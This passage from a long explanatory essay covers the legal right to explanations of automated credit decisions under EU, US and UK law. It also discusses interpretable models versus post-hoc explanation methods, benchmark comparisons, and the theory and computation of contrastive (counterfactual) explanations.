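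The case led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The CJEU interprets EU law for national courts, which then decide the case. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

The judges held that the article applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. They read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated. It also met the third condition, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A score is therefore an automated decision when it plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit.

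The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The ruling puts the duty to explain the score on the agency, which has the information.

The ruling's reach depends on how heavily lenders rely on the score. Reliance in "almost all cases" was enough, but the judges set no minimum, so an agency can still argue that its clients weigh the score against other evidence. The reasoning could also extend to a bank that calculates its own scores and has an employee confirm them. If the employee follows the score nearly every time, the score determines the result, as SCHUFA's did. But the judgment concerned two separate companies and does not settle that case.

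On the same day, the Court limited how long credit agencies may keep a record that a German court has released someone from their remaining debts. The public insolvency register shows this for six months, but the agencies' own code of conduct let them keep the record for three years. The CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that agencies must delete the record once the six months are over. An applicant can enforce this only if she knows the record is still on her file.

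### What makes an explanation meaningful

The CJEU addressed the content of explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019. Its only explanation to CK had been that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

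The agency provided nothing more after losing, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the agency disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

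The CJEU, however, held that Article 15(1)(h) must give people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result, because they can't effectively contest a decision under Article 22 without understanding the reasons for it. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. This duty applies even when the model is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough to meet it.

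The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find the test met if the agency told CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a contrastive explanation, though the judges do not call it one. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) presents the method a little more generally, saying it "could in particular be appropriate", but a press release is not binding. Even the judgment permits the method without requiring it.

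The suggestion also leaves open which contrast the lender gives. Suppose the applicant who was refused 10,000 euros would have been approved with 4,000 euros less debt, with no late payments, or if she had been 12 years older. The first contrast gives her a goal, the second could help her notice that someone else's late payments are on her file, and the third might be grounds for a discrimination complaint. All three describe a variation in her data that changes the result, so a lender that has to provide only one can choose whichever is least awkward for itself.

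The applicant can check her file without any explanation of the model. The CJEU pointed out that the opening words of Article 15(1) already entitle people to see the data an organisation holds about them and check that the data are correct. This right also applies when a human made the decision.

### Trade secrets

An Austrian statute generally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must submit that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies when the explanation would reveal other people's data, such as the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted.

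This arrangement stops companies from deciding for themselves what to keep secret, as SAS effectively did in Houston. It also lets someone with access to the protected material check whether the explanation is true. But it can be slow, and few people would persist as long as CK did over a contract for 10 euros a month. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the ruling in Luxembourg, and the case then still had to go back to Vienna.

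National courts had previously required less disclosure. Górski describes rulings in Amsterdam and Austria under which companies had to disclose only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had wanted companies to disclose both these weights and the reasons for the individual result. Aggregate weights can mislead an individual. For example, income might account for half of a model's decisions overall, while one particular application was rejected because of a poor credit history.

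### Consumer credit and the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions leave out many loans, because bank employees often make the final decision. The revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers many of these loans. EU countries have had to apply it through their national laws since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can request an explanation whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. Górski considers this condition much easier to meet than the GDPR's requirement that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing.

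The lender must give her a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Górski finds it unclear whether explaining the "logic" means giving a notice that the bank used AI, a list of the data, the factors behind the individual result, or a set of equations. Because the directive and the GDPR use similar language, the *Dun & Bradstreet* test is the best available guide, and it would rule out the bare notice and the equations.

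Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation in other fields too. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, even if a human makes the final decision. The list includes systems used in hiring, education and public benefits, and Article 86 covers everything on it except safety systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

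Credit scoring is on the list, but Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. That may go too far, because the exclusion applies only "to the extent that" another law gives the same right. The Consumer Credit Directive protects people who borrow for private purposes, so a self-employed plumber who wants a loan for a work van falls outside it. He also falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender's employee really makes the decision, but Article 86 could still entitle him to an explanation.

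The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still gives, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general start date stayed the same while the requirements for Annex III systems moved to 2 December 2027. The amended list of exceptions, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so, read literally, it has applied since August 2026.

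But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that in practice the right follows the later timetable, and there are two good reasons to agree. First, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply until December 2027. Second, a new version of Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system in use before December 2027 will already be on the market by then. Anyone who relies on Article 86 today therefore has a weak case.

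The exemption could weaken the right well beyond 2027. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble to the amendments that it also covers later copies of the same model. An employer could buy a hiring program in 2029 and avoid the new rules because the developer sold the first copy in 2027 and has not significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other systems, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change, since lenders retrain their models regularly.

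### The United States and the United Kingdom

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as amended in 1976, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender that rejects an application must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary on the rule, more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her.

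The commentary describes an acceptable way to pick the reasons when a scoring system awards points for each factor. The lender compares the applicant's points with the average points of people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose those people averaged 40 points for debts, 35 for payment history, 30 for income and 15 for time in their job, and the applicant received 25, 15, 28 and 14. Her shortfalls are 15, 20, 2 and 1, so the lender would give payment history and debts as the reasons in the notice.

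This works for a points table but not for an ensemble of 500 trees, which does not award points to separate factors. The lender needs a post-hoc method such as Shapley values to divide the score among the factors, and different methods can produce different reasons. In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB took the position that a model's complexity does not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons, and that lenders may not choose the closest reason on a sample form if it does not reflect the actual reason. An agency can easily withdraw such guidance, and the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the guidance, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

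An American applicant gets her reasons, or notice of her right to them, without having to prove that a program made the decision. In this respect she is better off than a European relying on the GDPR. But she can't tell from "excessive debts" alone whether she needs to pay off 500 euros or 5,000. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau that supplied it and to tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. This may be the most useful part of the letter for someone with a stranger's late payments on her record.

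Outside credit, federal law provides no comparable general right to reasons. California will fill part of this gap from January 2027, when its privacy regulations will require businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing and education, to inform people beforehand and answer their questions afterwards. A person can ask what the business used the technology for, how the technology processed her data to reach its output, and how the business used that output in its decision. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so a business can avoid them by giving the decision to someone who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to depart from it. California's privacy law also exempts data that federal financial privacy law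 already covers, so the rules will do little for most people refused a bank loan.

Since February 2026, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make significant decisions by purely automated means in most cases, whereas the EU's GDPR prohibits them unless an exception applies. Britain keeps the stricter rules for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must give people information about an automated decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision now counts as purely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules still apply if someone only signs it off as a matter of routine. The Act does not specify how detailed the information must be. British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling into account, but it does not bind them.

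### What legal experts think of existing explanations

These laws describe what an explanation should achieve and leave the choice of method to the organisation. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether existing methods satisfy people who know the law. The researchers gave academics and practitioners working on law and AI a fictional case in which a bank's automated system assesses a customer's loan application, and showed them several types of explanation. These included contrastive explanations and SHAP, a popular way of calculating Shapley values. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six follow-up interviews and sorted the answers into recurring themes.

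The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts thought an explanation was more compliant the better it enabled people to exercise their rights. The CJEU reasoned the same way in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The experts also raised the conflict of interest between the bank, which chooses and produces the explanation, and the customer, who may want to use it against the bank.

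The study included only nine hand-picked experts, so it cannot show how common these opinions are among lawyers. It also did not test whether customers could use the explanations. But these experts, who work on AI and the law, struggled with an explanation of a loan refusal, so most applicants will probably do no better.

### Matching methods to legal duties

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which explanation methods suit which legal duties. They started with 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the methods that at least ten of the surveys discussed. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as whether it names only features that influenced the output, whether it names all of them, and whether it explains similar cases similarly. A legal expert on the team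 identified which properties each article of the AI Act makes mandatory or desirable, and a formula combined these with the ratings into a compliance score.

SHAP received the top rating of 5 both for naming only relevant features and for completeness, meaning that it didn't miss any, and a 4 for stability. LIME got no rating above 3. DiCE, a widely used program for generating contrastive examples, received a 5 for naming only relevant features and a 4 for brevity, but only a 3 for completeness and a 1 for stability. DiCE starts its search from a random point, so running it twice on the same application can produce different advice. Both answers may be correct, because both altered records would get the loan. But a bank would find it hard to defend telling one customer to reduce her debts and another with the same record to increase her income.

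The ratings are judgments based on published research, not measurements. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT propose initial scores, then changed every one after reviewing the literature. They stress that the ratings only compare these methods with one another, and that a high compliance score does not prove compliance. An explanation can also be rated highly for accuracy and still be hard to understand. SHAP was rated highest for faithfulness to the model, yet it was among the methods that State and colleagues' experts had seen.

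*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) recommends keeping the existing methods and attaching to each explanation a short, plain description of what it does and does not show. The card could help developers meet their duty under Article 13 of the AI Act to tell the organisations using a system how to interpret it, and help those organisations answer requests under Article 86. A card for a contrastive explanation might warn that the bank could change its model before the customer applies again.

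Górski doubts that technical explanations can satisfy the law in dealings with consumers, however well they are labelled. He argues that they were designed for developers looking for bugs, and cites studies in which lawyers did not know what to make of them. In one, the software highlighted the passages of a text that had most influenced its classification, whereas lawyers are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. (These participants were classifying legal texts, so the results apply only indirectly to someone refused a loan.)

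Górski wants the bank to justify its decision instead. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to just cite a credit score either. It should state which categories of data it used, why they are relevant, how it built the profile and what part the profile played in the decision. European data protection guidelines already recommend much of this.

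His proposal comes close to the normative explanations that Vredenburgh wants, and it would give the applicant something she could dispute. But a justification written separately from the model may have little to do with why the model refused her. A bank could send a convincing letter about her debts when the deciding feature was her postcode. The CJEU guards against this by requiring an explanation of the principles *actually applied*. To meet that standard, the bank would have to show that the model's output changes when the debts do, and then explain why it treats debts of that size as a sign that someone will not repay.

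## Would a model that people can read remove the need for explanation tools?

If a bank used a model that people could read, nobody would need a separate method to find out whether an applicant's debts or her postcode led to a refusal. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models, and that trying to explain opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

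### Rudin's argument

On this view, a post-hoc explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If a surrogate model matched the opaque model on every input, the bank could make its decisions with the surrogate and discard the original. So if the bank still needs the original, the surrogate must differ from it for some applicants. This is a strong argument against surrogates that approximate a whole model, but it is weaker against contrastive examples, which anyone with access to the model can check.

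Rudin also argues that readable models often lose little or no accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as the number of late payments. They can even improve it. Rudin's team once predicted failures in New York City's power grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and reprocessing the data, a benefit that benchmarks on fixed datasets cannot measure.

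Rudin suggests two policies. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate interpretable ones are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of the strict rule in which the organisation must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely qualify. Such a proof would be almost impossible because nobody can try every possible interpretable model. The weaker policy only requires a comparison that a competent developer should make anyway.

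### How three readable models work

A point score gives a few whole-number points for each feature and adds them up. Suppose the bank that refused the loan of 10,000 euros had used this invented score, in which more points mean more risk:

| Feature | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | The applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | up to 5,000 euros | 5,001 to 8,000 euros | over 8,000 euros | 9,000 euros: 2 |
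| Late payments in the past year | none | one | two or more | two: 2 |
| Income | 30,000 euros or more | under 30,000 euros | | 28,000 euros: 1 |
| Time in current job | two years or more | under two years | | three years: 0 |

She has five points, which correspond to a 26% risk of default in the bank's conversion table. Four points correspond to 21% and three to 16%, so a bank with a 20% threshold refuses everyone with four points or more.

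Experts have designed such scores by hand since at least 1928, when a criminologist made one for parole violations. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin describes, learns them from data. It chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10 to best fit past cases, with a penalty for each feature it uses. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is easier but tends to give less accurate scores.

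A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that applies determines the output. Rudin gives an example, produced by an algorithm called CORELS, that predicts whether someone will be re-arrested within two years. Its three rules, in order, predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and object to it.

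An additive model has a separate curve for each feature, showing how much each value adds to or subtracts from the risk score. The curves can bend, so they are more flexible than a few point bands. For example, moderate debts might carry less risk than no debts, because people who have never borrowed have no record of repaying. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, builds its curves from many small trees that each use one feature. It can also include tables for selected pairs of features, so that debts can count for more when income is low.

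### Many good models for the same data

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with loan data from the American credit-scoring company FICO. Boosted trees predicted default correctly in 72.3% of cases, an eight-layer neural network in 72.2%, logistic regression in 73.1% and a readable two-layer additive model in 73.8%. These differences mean little, because the results varied by two or three points between test samples. A single tree with seven leaves reached about 72%.

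Their explanation begins with noise. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one falls ill, and no model can classify both correctly. When much of the error is unavoidable, many models are about equally good. Models can be pictured as points in a space, with those that give similar outputs close together. If every complex model has a simple one nearby, a large region of good models will contain simple ones too. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which these good, simple models can be proved to exist.

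The argument is weakest in assuming that a simple model is always available. Rudin and colleagues support this assumption partly with a theorem that any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single deeper tree, but a tree equivalent to 500 others could be far too large to read. For most datasets, developers will have to search for a good small model to find out whether one exists.

The effect also means that a refused applicant could get different reasons from two equally good models. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled a feature called "ExternalRiskEstimate" in the FICO data, loss, a measure of error, rose by 18% for the boosted trees but by only 1% for the additive model. The models' decisions about an applicant might even differ, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

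### How much accuracy readable models give up

Many benchmarks report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Additive models often match boosted trees. On 40 real and synthetic datasets, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.919 for the EBM and 0.917 for both LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular boosted-tree programs. In heart disease screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that the EBM scored within 0.001 of the best other models. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compares seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets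 and finds "no strict trade-off". *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews 143 papers and finds that neither type of model consistently performed better, although neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets.

Additive models may also handle unfamiliar cases better. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) took 40 datasets, removed whole groups of similar cases from the training data, and tested models on those cases. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. This could matter to a lender that starts serving a new group of customers, although the models in this test predicted quantities rather than yes-or-no outcomes.

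Other results are less favourable. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranks models on 51 carefully chosen datasets using Elo ratings, as used in chess. In one version of the ranking, a tuned LightGBM scores 1,532 and a tuned EBM scores 1,292. That 240-point gap means LightGBM should win about 80% of comparisons, though perhaps by tiny margins.

The strongest competition now comes from pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks already trained on a large number of other tables, many of them artificial. A bank gives the network its past cases and the new applicant's record, and the network makes a prediction without further training. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), two versions of the TabPFN model lead the TabArena ranking. Even EXAONE-Tabular, which ranks below them, is 365 points ahead of a tuned CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, and should beat it in 89%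 of comparisons. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that researchers still understand very little about how these networks reach their predictions.

In lending, the advantage is smaller. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The average AUC was 0.764 for TabPFN-3, 0.750 for CatBoost and 0.715 for logistic regression. TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 with 750 past cases to 0.009 with 30,000, so a large bank would probably gain less from it. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, so a bank that refuses everyone above a fixed risk would need to correct the estimates first.

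Baesens and colleagues did not test modern additive models, rule lists or point scores, so their results show what a bank might lose by using logistic regression, but not how much of that loss it could avoid with a better model that people can still read.

Outside lending, State and colleagues used the Adult Income data, where the task is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They report an accuracy of 0.802 for a tree three questions deep, 0.804 for a random forest (an ensemble of trees trained separately), 0.814 for a neural network and 0.851 for XGBoost. In 100,000 decisions, the small tree would misjudge 19,800 people and XGBoost 14,900. The difference of 4,900 is a net figure, since the tree would also be right about some people whom XGBoost misjudges. The random forest, which is as hard to read as XGBoost, would make only 200 fewer errors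 than the tree.

If these were loan decisions, 4,900 extra errors would be a lot to accept in exchange for a model that people can read in a minute. But a tree with at most eight leaves is an extreme case. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the EBM as competitive with XGBoost on benchmarks that include the same income data. The loss of accuracy seems to come mainly from keeping a model very small, rather than from giving it a form that people can read.

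In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods for building readable models on 216 datasets. They found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, so a bank, for example, would have to try several. The methods designed to keep models small took much longer to train.

### Models that are readable only in form

The EBM that matched boosted trees on the 40 datasets averaged 2,278 components on the real data and 4,765 on the synthetic data. Reading 2,278 components at ten seconds each would take more than six hours. The compact models in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* had between 94 and 140 components. The two that the paper proposes had an AUC 0.006 to 0.014 below the three leading models.

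A refused applicant does not have to read the whole model. In an additive model with 20 features and no feature pairs, she needs only the 20 numbers that make up her own score. Rudin describes another type of model, a list of grounds for refusal such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades", where one matching ground is enough to refuse the loan. The list could have hundreds of entries, and the bank would need to show her only one. But if she fixes that problem, another entry may still apply.

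A system can also use a readable model for some people and an opaque one for the rest. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) studies trees that decide the cases they handle well and pass the others to the opaque model. This limits the loss of accuracy, but the people whose cases are passed on still need a post-hoc explanation.

A short model can also depend on features that nobody can read. "ExternalRiskEstimate" in the FICO data appears, from its name, to be a risk score that somebody else calculated. A bank's entire model could be the rule "refuse if the credit agency's score is below 600". Everyone could follow that rule, but an applicant with a score of 580 would still not know why she was refused, like the woman in the SCHUFA case, whose lender could not explain the score. A readable model helps only if its inputs are facts that the applicant can recognise and check.

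The inputs are a bigger problem with text and images, because a single pixel or word means little on its own. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on images but points to networks that are partly readable. One identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. A viewer can see which parts the network matched, but the network also learned how to measure similarity, so the viewer can't tell why it counted two heads as alike. Hiring software that reads CVs raises the same difficulty, and so may credit models like Affirm's, which use sequences of events.

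Finally, a company may keep a readable model secret. Rudin infers from the documentation of COMPAS that people could understand it if its owner published it. The owner has little reason to publish it, since courts could then use the formula without paying. Competitors can also copy a simple model more easily than a complicated one, which gives companies a reason to add complexity. Companies may argue that applicants would game a published score. Rudin replies that improving a well-designed score should mean becoming more creditworthy. Paying off debts does make an applicant more creditworthy, but switching to a phone brand that correlates with repayment does not, even if it raises the score.

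### Whether people catch more errors

A readable model sometimes makes mistakes easier to spot. In the pneumonia study, researchers noticed a pattern that could have killed patients because they could read the model's rule about asthma. But experiments with ordinary users have been less encouraging.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the two-feature calculation were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, participants who could see the calculation were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra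 information had overloaded them.

Technical training does not fully solve the problem. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used displays of additive models and Shapley values, in sessions with 11 of them and a survey of 197. Many trusted the displays too much, and few could accurately describe what they showed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of public policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable.

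The apartment experiments weaken the case for relying on a loan officer to notice errors just because the model is readable. They do not refute Rudin, because they tested people who checked one prediction after another, while Rudin's main examples involve experts who examine a model for a long time before anyone uses it. An applicant differs from both groups because she knows her own history and has a strong reason to check it.

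### What the applicant can work out from the point score

With the point score, the applicant can see exactly how the bank reached its estimate. If the two late payments belong to a stranger, she can subtract their two points and show that she qualifies. But she can't learn from the score why the bank considers income relevant, or whether a 20% threshold is reasonable.

She can also work out what would have changed the result. She needs to lose two points, and there are five ways to do it:

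- reduce her debts to 5,000 euros
- have no late payments in the past year
- reduce her debts to 8,000 euros and have only one late payment
- reduce her debts to 8,000 euros and earn at least 30,000 euros
- have only one late payment and earn at least 30,000 euros

The score does not show which of these changes is easiest for her. Rudin makes this objection to contrastive explanations of opaque models, because the best change depends on what each would require of the person, which is hard to find out and may turn out differently once she tries. The objection applies equally to readable models.

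With four features, there are few enough combinations to list by hand. With 20 curves or a tree with several hundred leaves, she would need a program to find the changes that lead to an approval. That program is itself an explanation tool, but it can search the bank's actual rules, so its answers do not depend on how well a surrogate imitates them.

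## What is a contrastive explanation, and how is one computed?

A program that looks for changes leading to an approval needs a definition of what to find. Most combine an idea from philosophy about what people want to know when they ask "why?" with a search procedure from 2017.

### Fact and foil

A farmer may blame a famine in India on the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses this example to argue that both can be right because they answer different questions. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why India has one when other countries do not. Many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", even if people leave out the second half. The fact is what happened, and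 the foil is the alternative. Lipton had already defended this view in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990).

Which causes explain a fact depends on the foil. Another philosopher, David Lewis, suggested explaining a fact by citing one of its causes that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that the Monash invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had invited Lewis too, in which case it would not explain his choice. Lipton instead requires a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. By this standard, if a bank refuses an applicant with two late payments and approves her colleague, the late payments explain the different decisions only if the colleague had a better payment record.

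Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought these ideas to AI researchers, most of whom relied on their own intuitions about good explanations. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The publications suggest that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and expect one or two causes rather than a complete list. A foil makes it easier to select those causes. Suppose a program labels an animal in a photograph as a beetle. A complete explanation would cover its legs, eyes and wings, but someone who expected a spider only needs to hear that it has six legs.

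Philosophers disagree about whether all scientific explanations are contrastive or none are, as Shan describes in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*. Miller also cites the view that people who are merely curious often have no foil in mind. But someone who has just been denied a loan was hoping for a different result, so she usually does have one.

A loan applicant who asks why she was refused may have different contrasts in mind. She may want to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, why it approved a colleague with the same salary, or why it approved her two years ago but not now. The answers might be her debts, the colleague's payment record and a stricter lending policy, respectively. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from hiring. A degree can explain why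 an employer hired someone instead of rejecting her, but not why it preferred her to another candidate with the same degree. Most methods for computing contrastive explanations compare a person's record with altered versions of that record. They can therefore explain why the bank did not approve her, but they do not address the colleague or the earlier loan.

### Why "counterfactual" is a confusing name

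Most AI researchers call these explanations counterfactual. State and colleagues avoid the word because it has a different meaning in the theory of causation, where a counterfactual describes what would have happened without some cause. For example, if nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit. Miller points out that a foil is instead a supposition about the result. The explanation then has to work backwards to the causes, which Lipton considers much vaguer. If the match had not lit, perhaps nobody struck it, or perhaps it was damp. Likewise, many different records would have led the bank to approve the loan, so a method needs some way of choosing among them.

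The two also differ in what they hold constant. If the applicant had earned more, she might have borrowed less, and a causal counterfactual has to include such consequences. A standard contrastive explanation changes the income in her record, keeps the other entries the same and reports the model's new output. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) compares such explanations with causal counterfactuals as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines them.

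### The search procedure

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form. They explain a model's score by identifying the values of some variables that led to it, and different values that would have led to another score if all other variables had stayed the same. Such an explanation describes the model and may make no sense as a description of the world. If a model gave higher scores to Capricorns, "you would have got the loan if you had been born on 1 January" could be a correct explanation.

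To find an explanation, a program looks for the altered record x′ that makes this expression as small as possible, while gradually increasing λ:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- **x** is the person's actual record, and **x′** is the altered one.
- **f(x′)** is the model's output for the altered record, and **y′** is the output the person wanted, such as the score needed for an approval. The squared difference is zero if the altered record gets exactly that output, and it grows as the output moves away from the target.
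- **d(x, x′)** is the distance between the two records. It makes small changes preferable to large ones.
- **λ** (lambda) sets how much missing the target matters compared with distance.

Training a neural network is a similar process, except that the training program adjusts the model's weights to fit the records. Here the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the record, as follows:

1. Start with a random record and a small λ.
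2. Work out how the expression would change if each feature went up or down slightly, and move the features in the direction that makes it smaller. Continue until no small step helps.
3. If the output is still too far from the target, increase λ and repeat step 2.
4. Repeat the whole search from other random records, and keep the best result.

The restarts are necessary because a search can get stuck at a record that is better than its neighbours but worse than another record further away. The results of the other searches can serve as alternative explanations.

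Step 2 works only if the model's output changes smoothly with its inputs, as a neural network's does. A decision tree's output stays the same until a feature crosses a split point, so small steps usually provide no information. This is a serious limitation in lending, since the banks in the European Central Bank's workshops mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring. Other methods avoid this problem, for instance by trying random records at increasing distances until the model approves one.

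### How far apart are two records?

A change of 1,000 euros can't be compared directly with a change of one year. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread in the data, then adding up the results. Suppose five people have debts of 2,000, 6,000, 10,000, 14,000 and 60,000 euros. The median is 10,000, and the five debts differ from it by 8,000, 4,000, 0, 4,000 and 50,000. The median of these differences, 4,000, is the median absolute deviation. The 60,000 euro debt has little effect on it, but raises the standard deviation to over 21,000.

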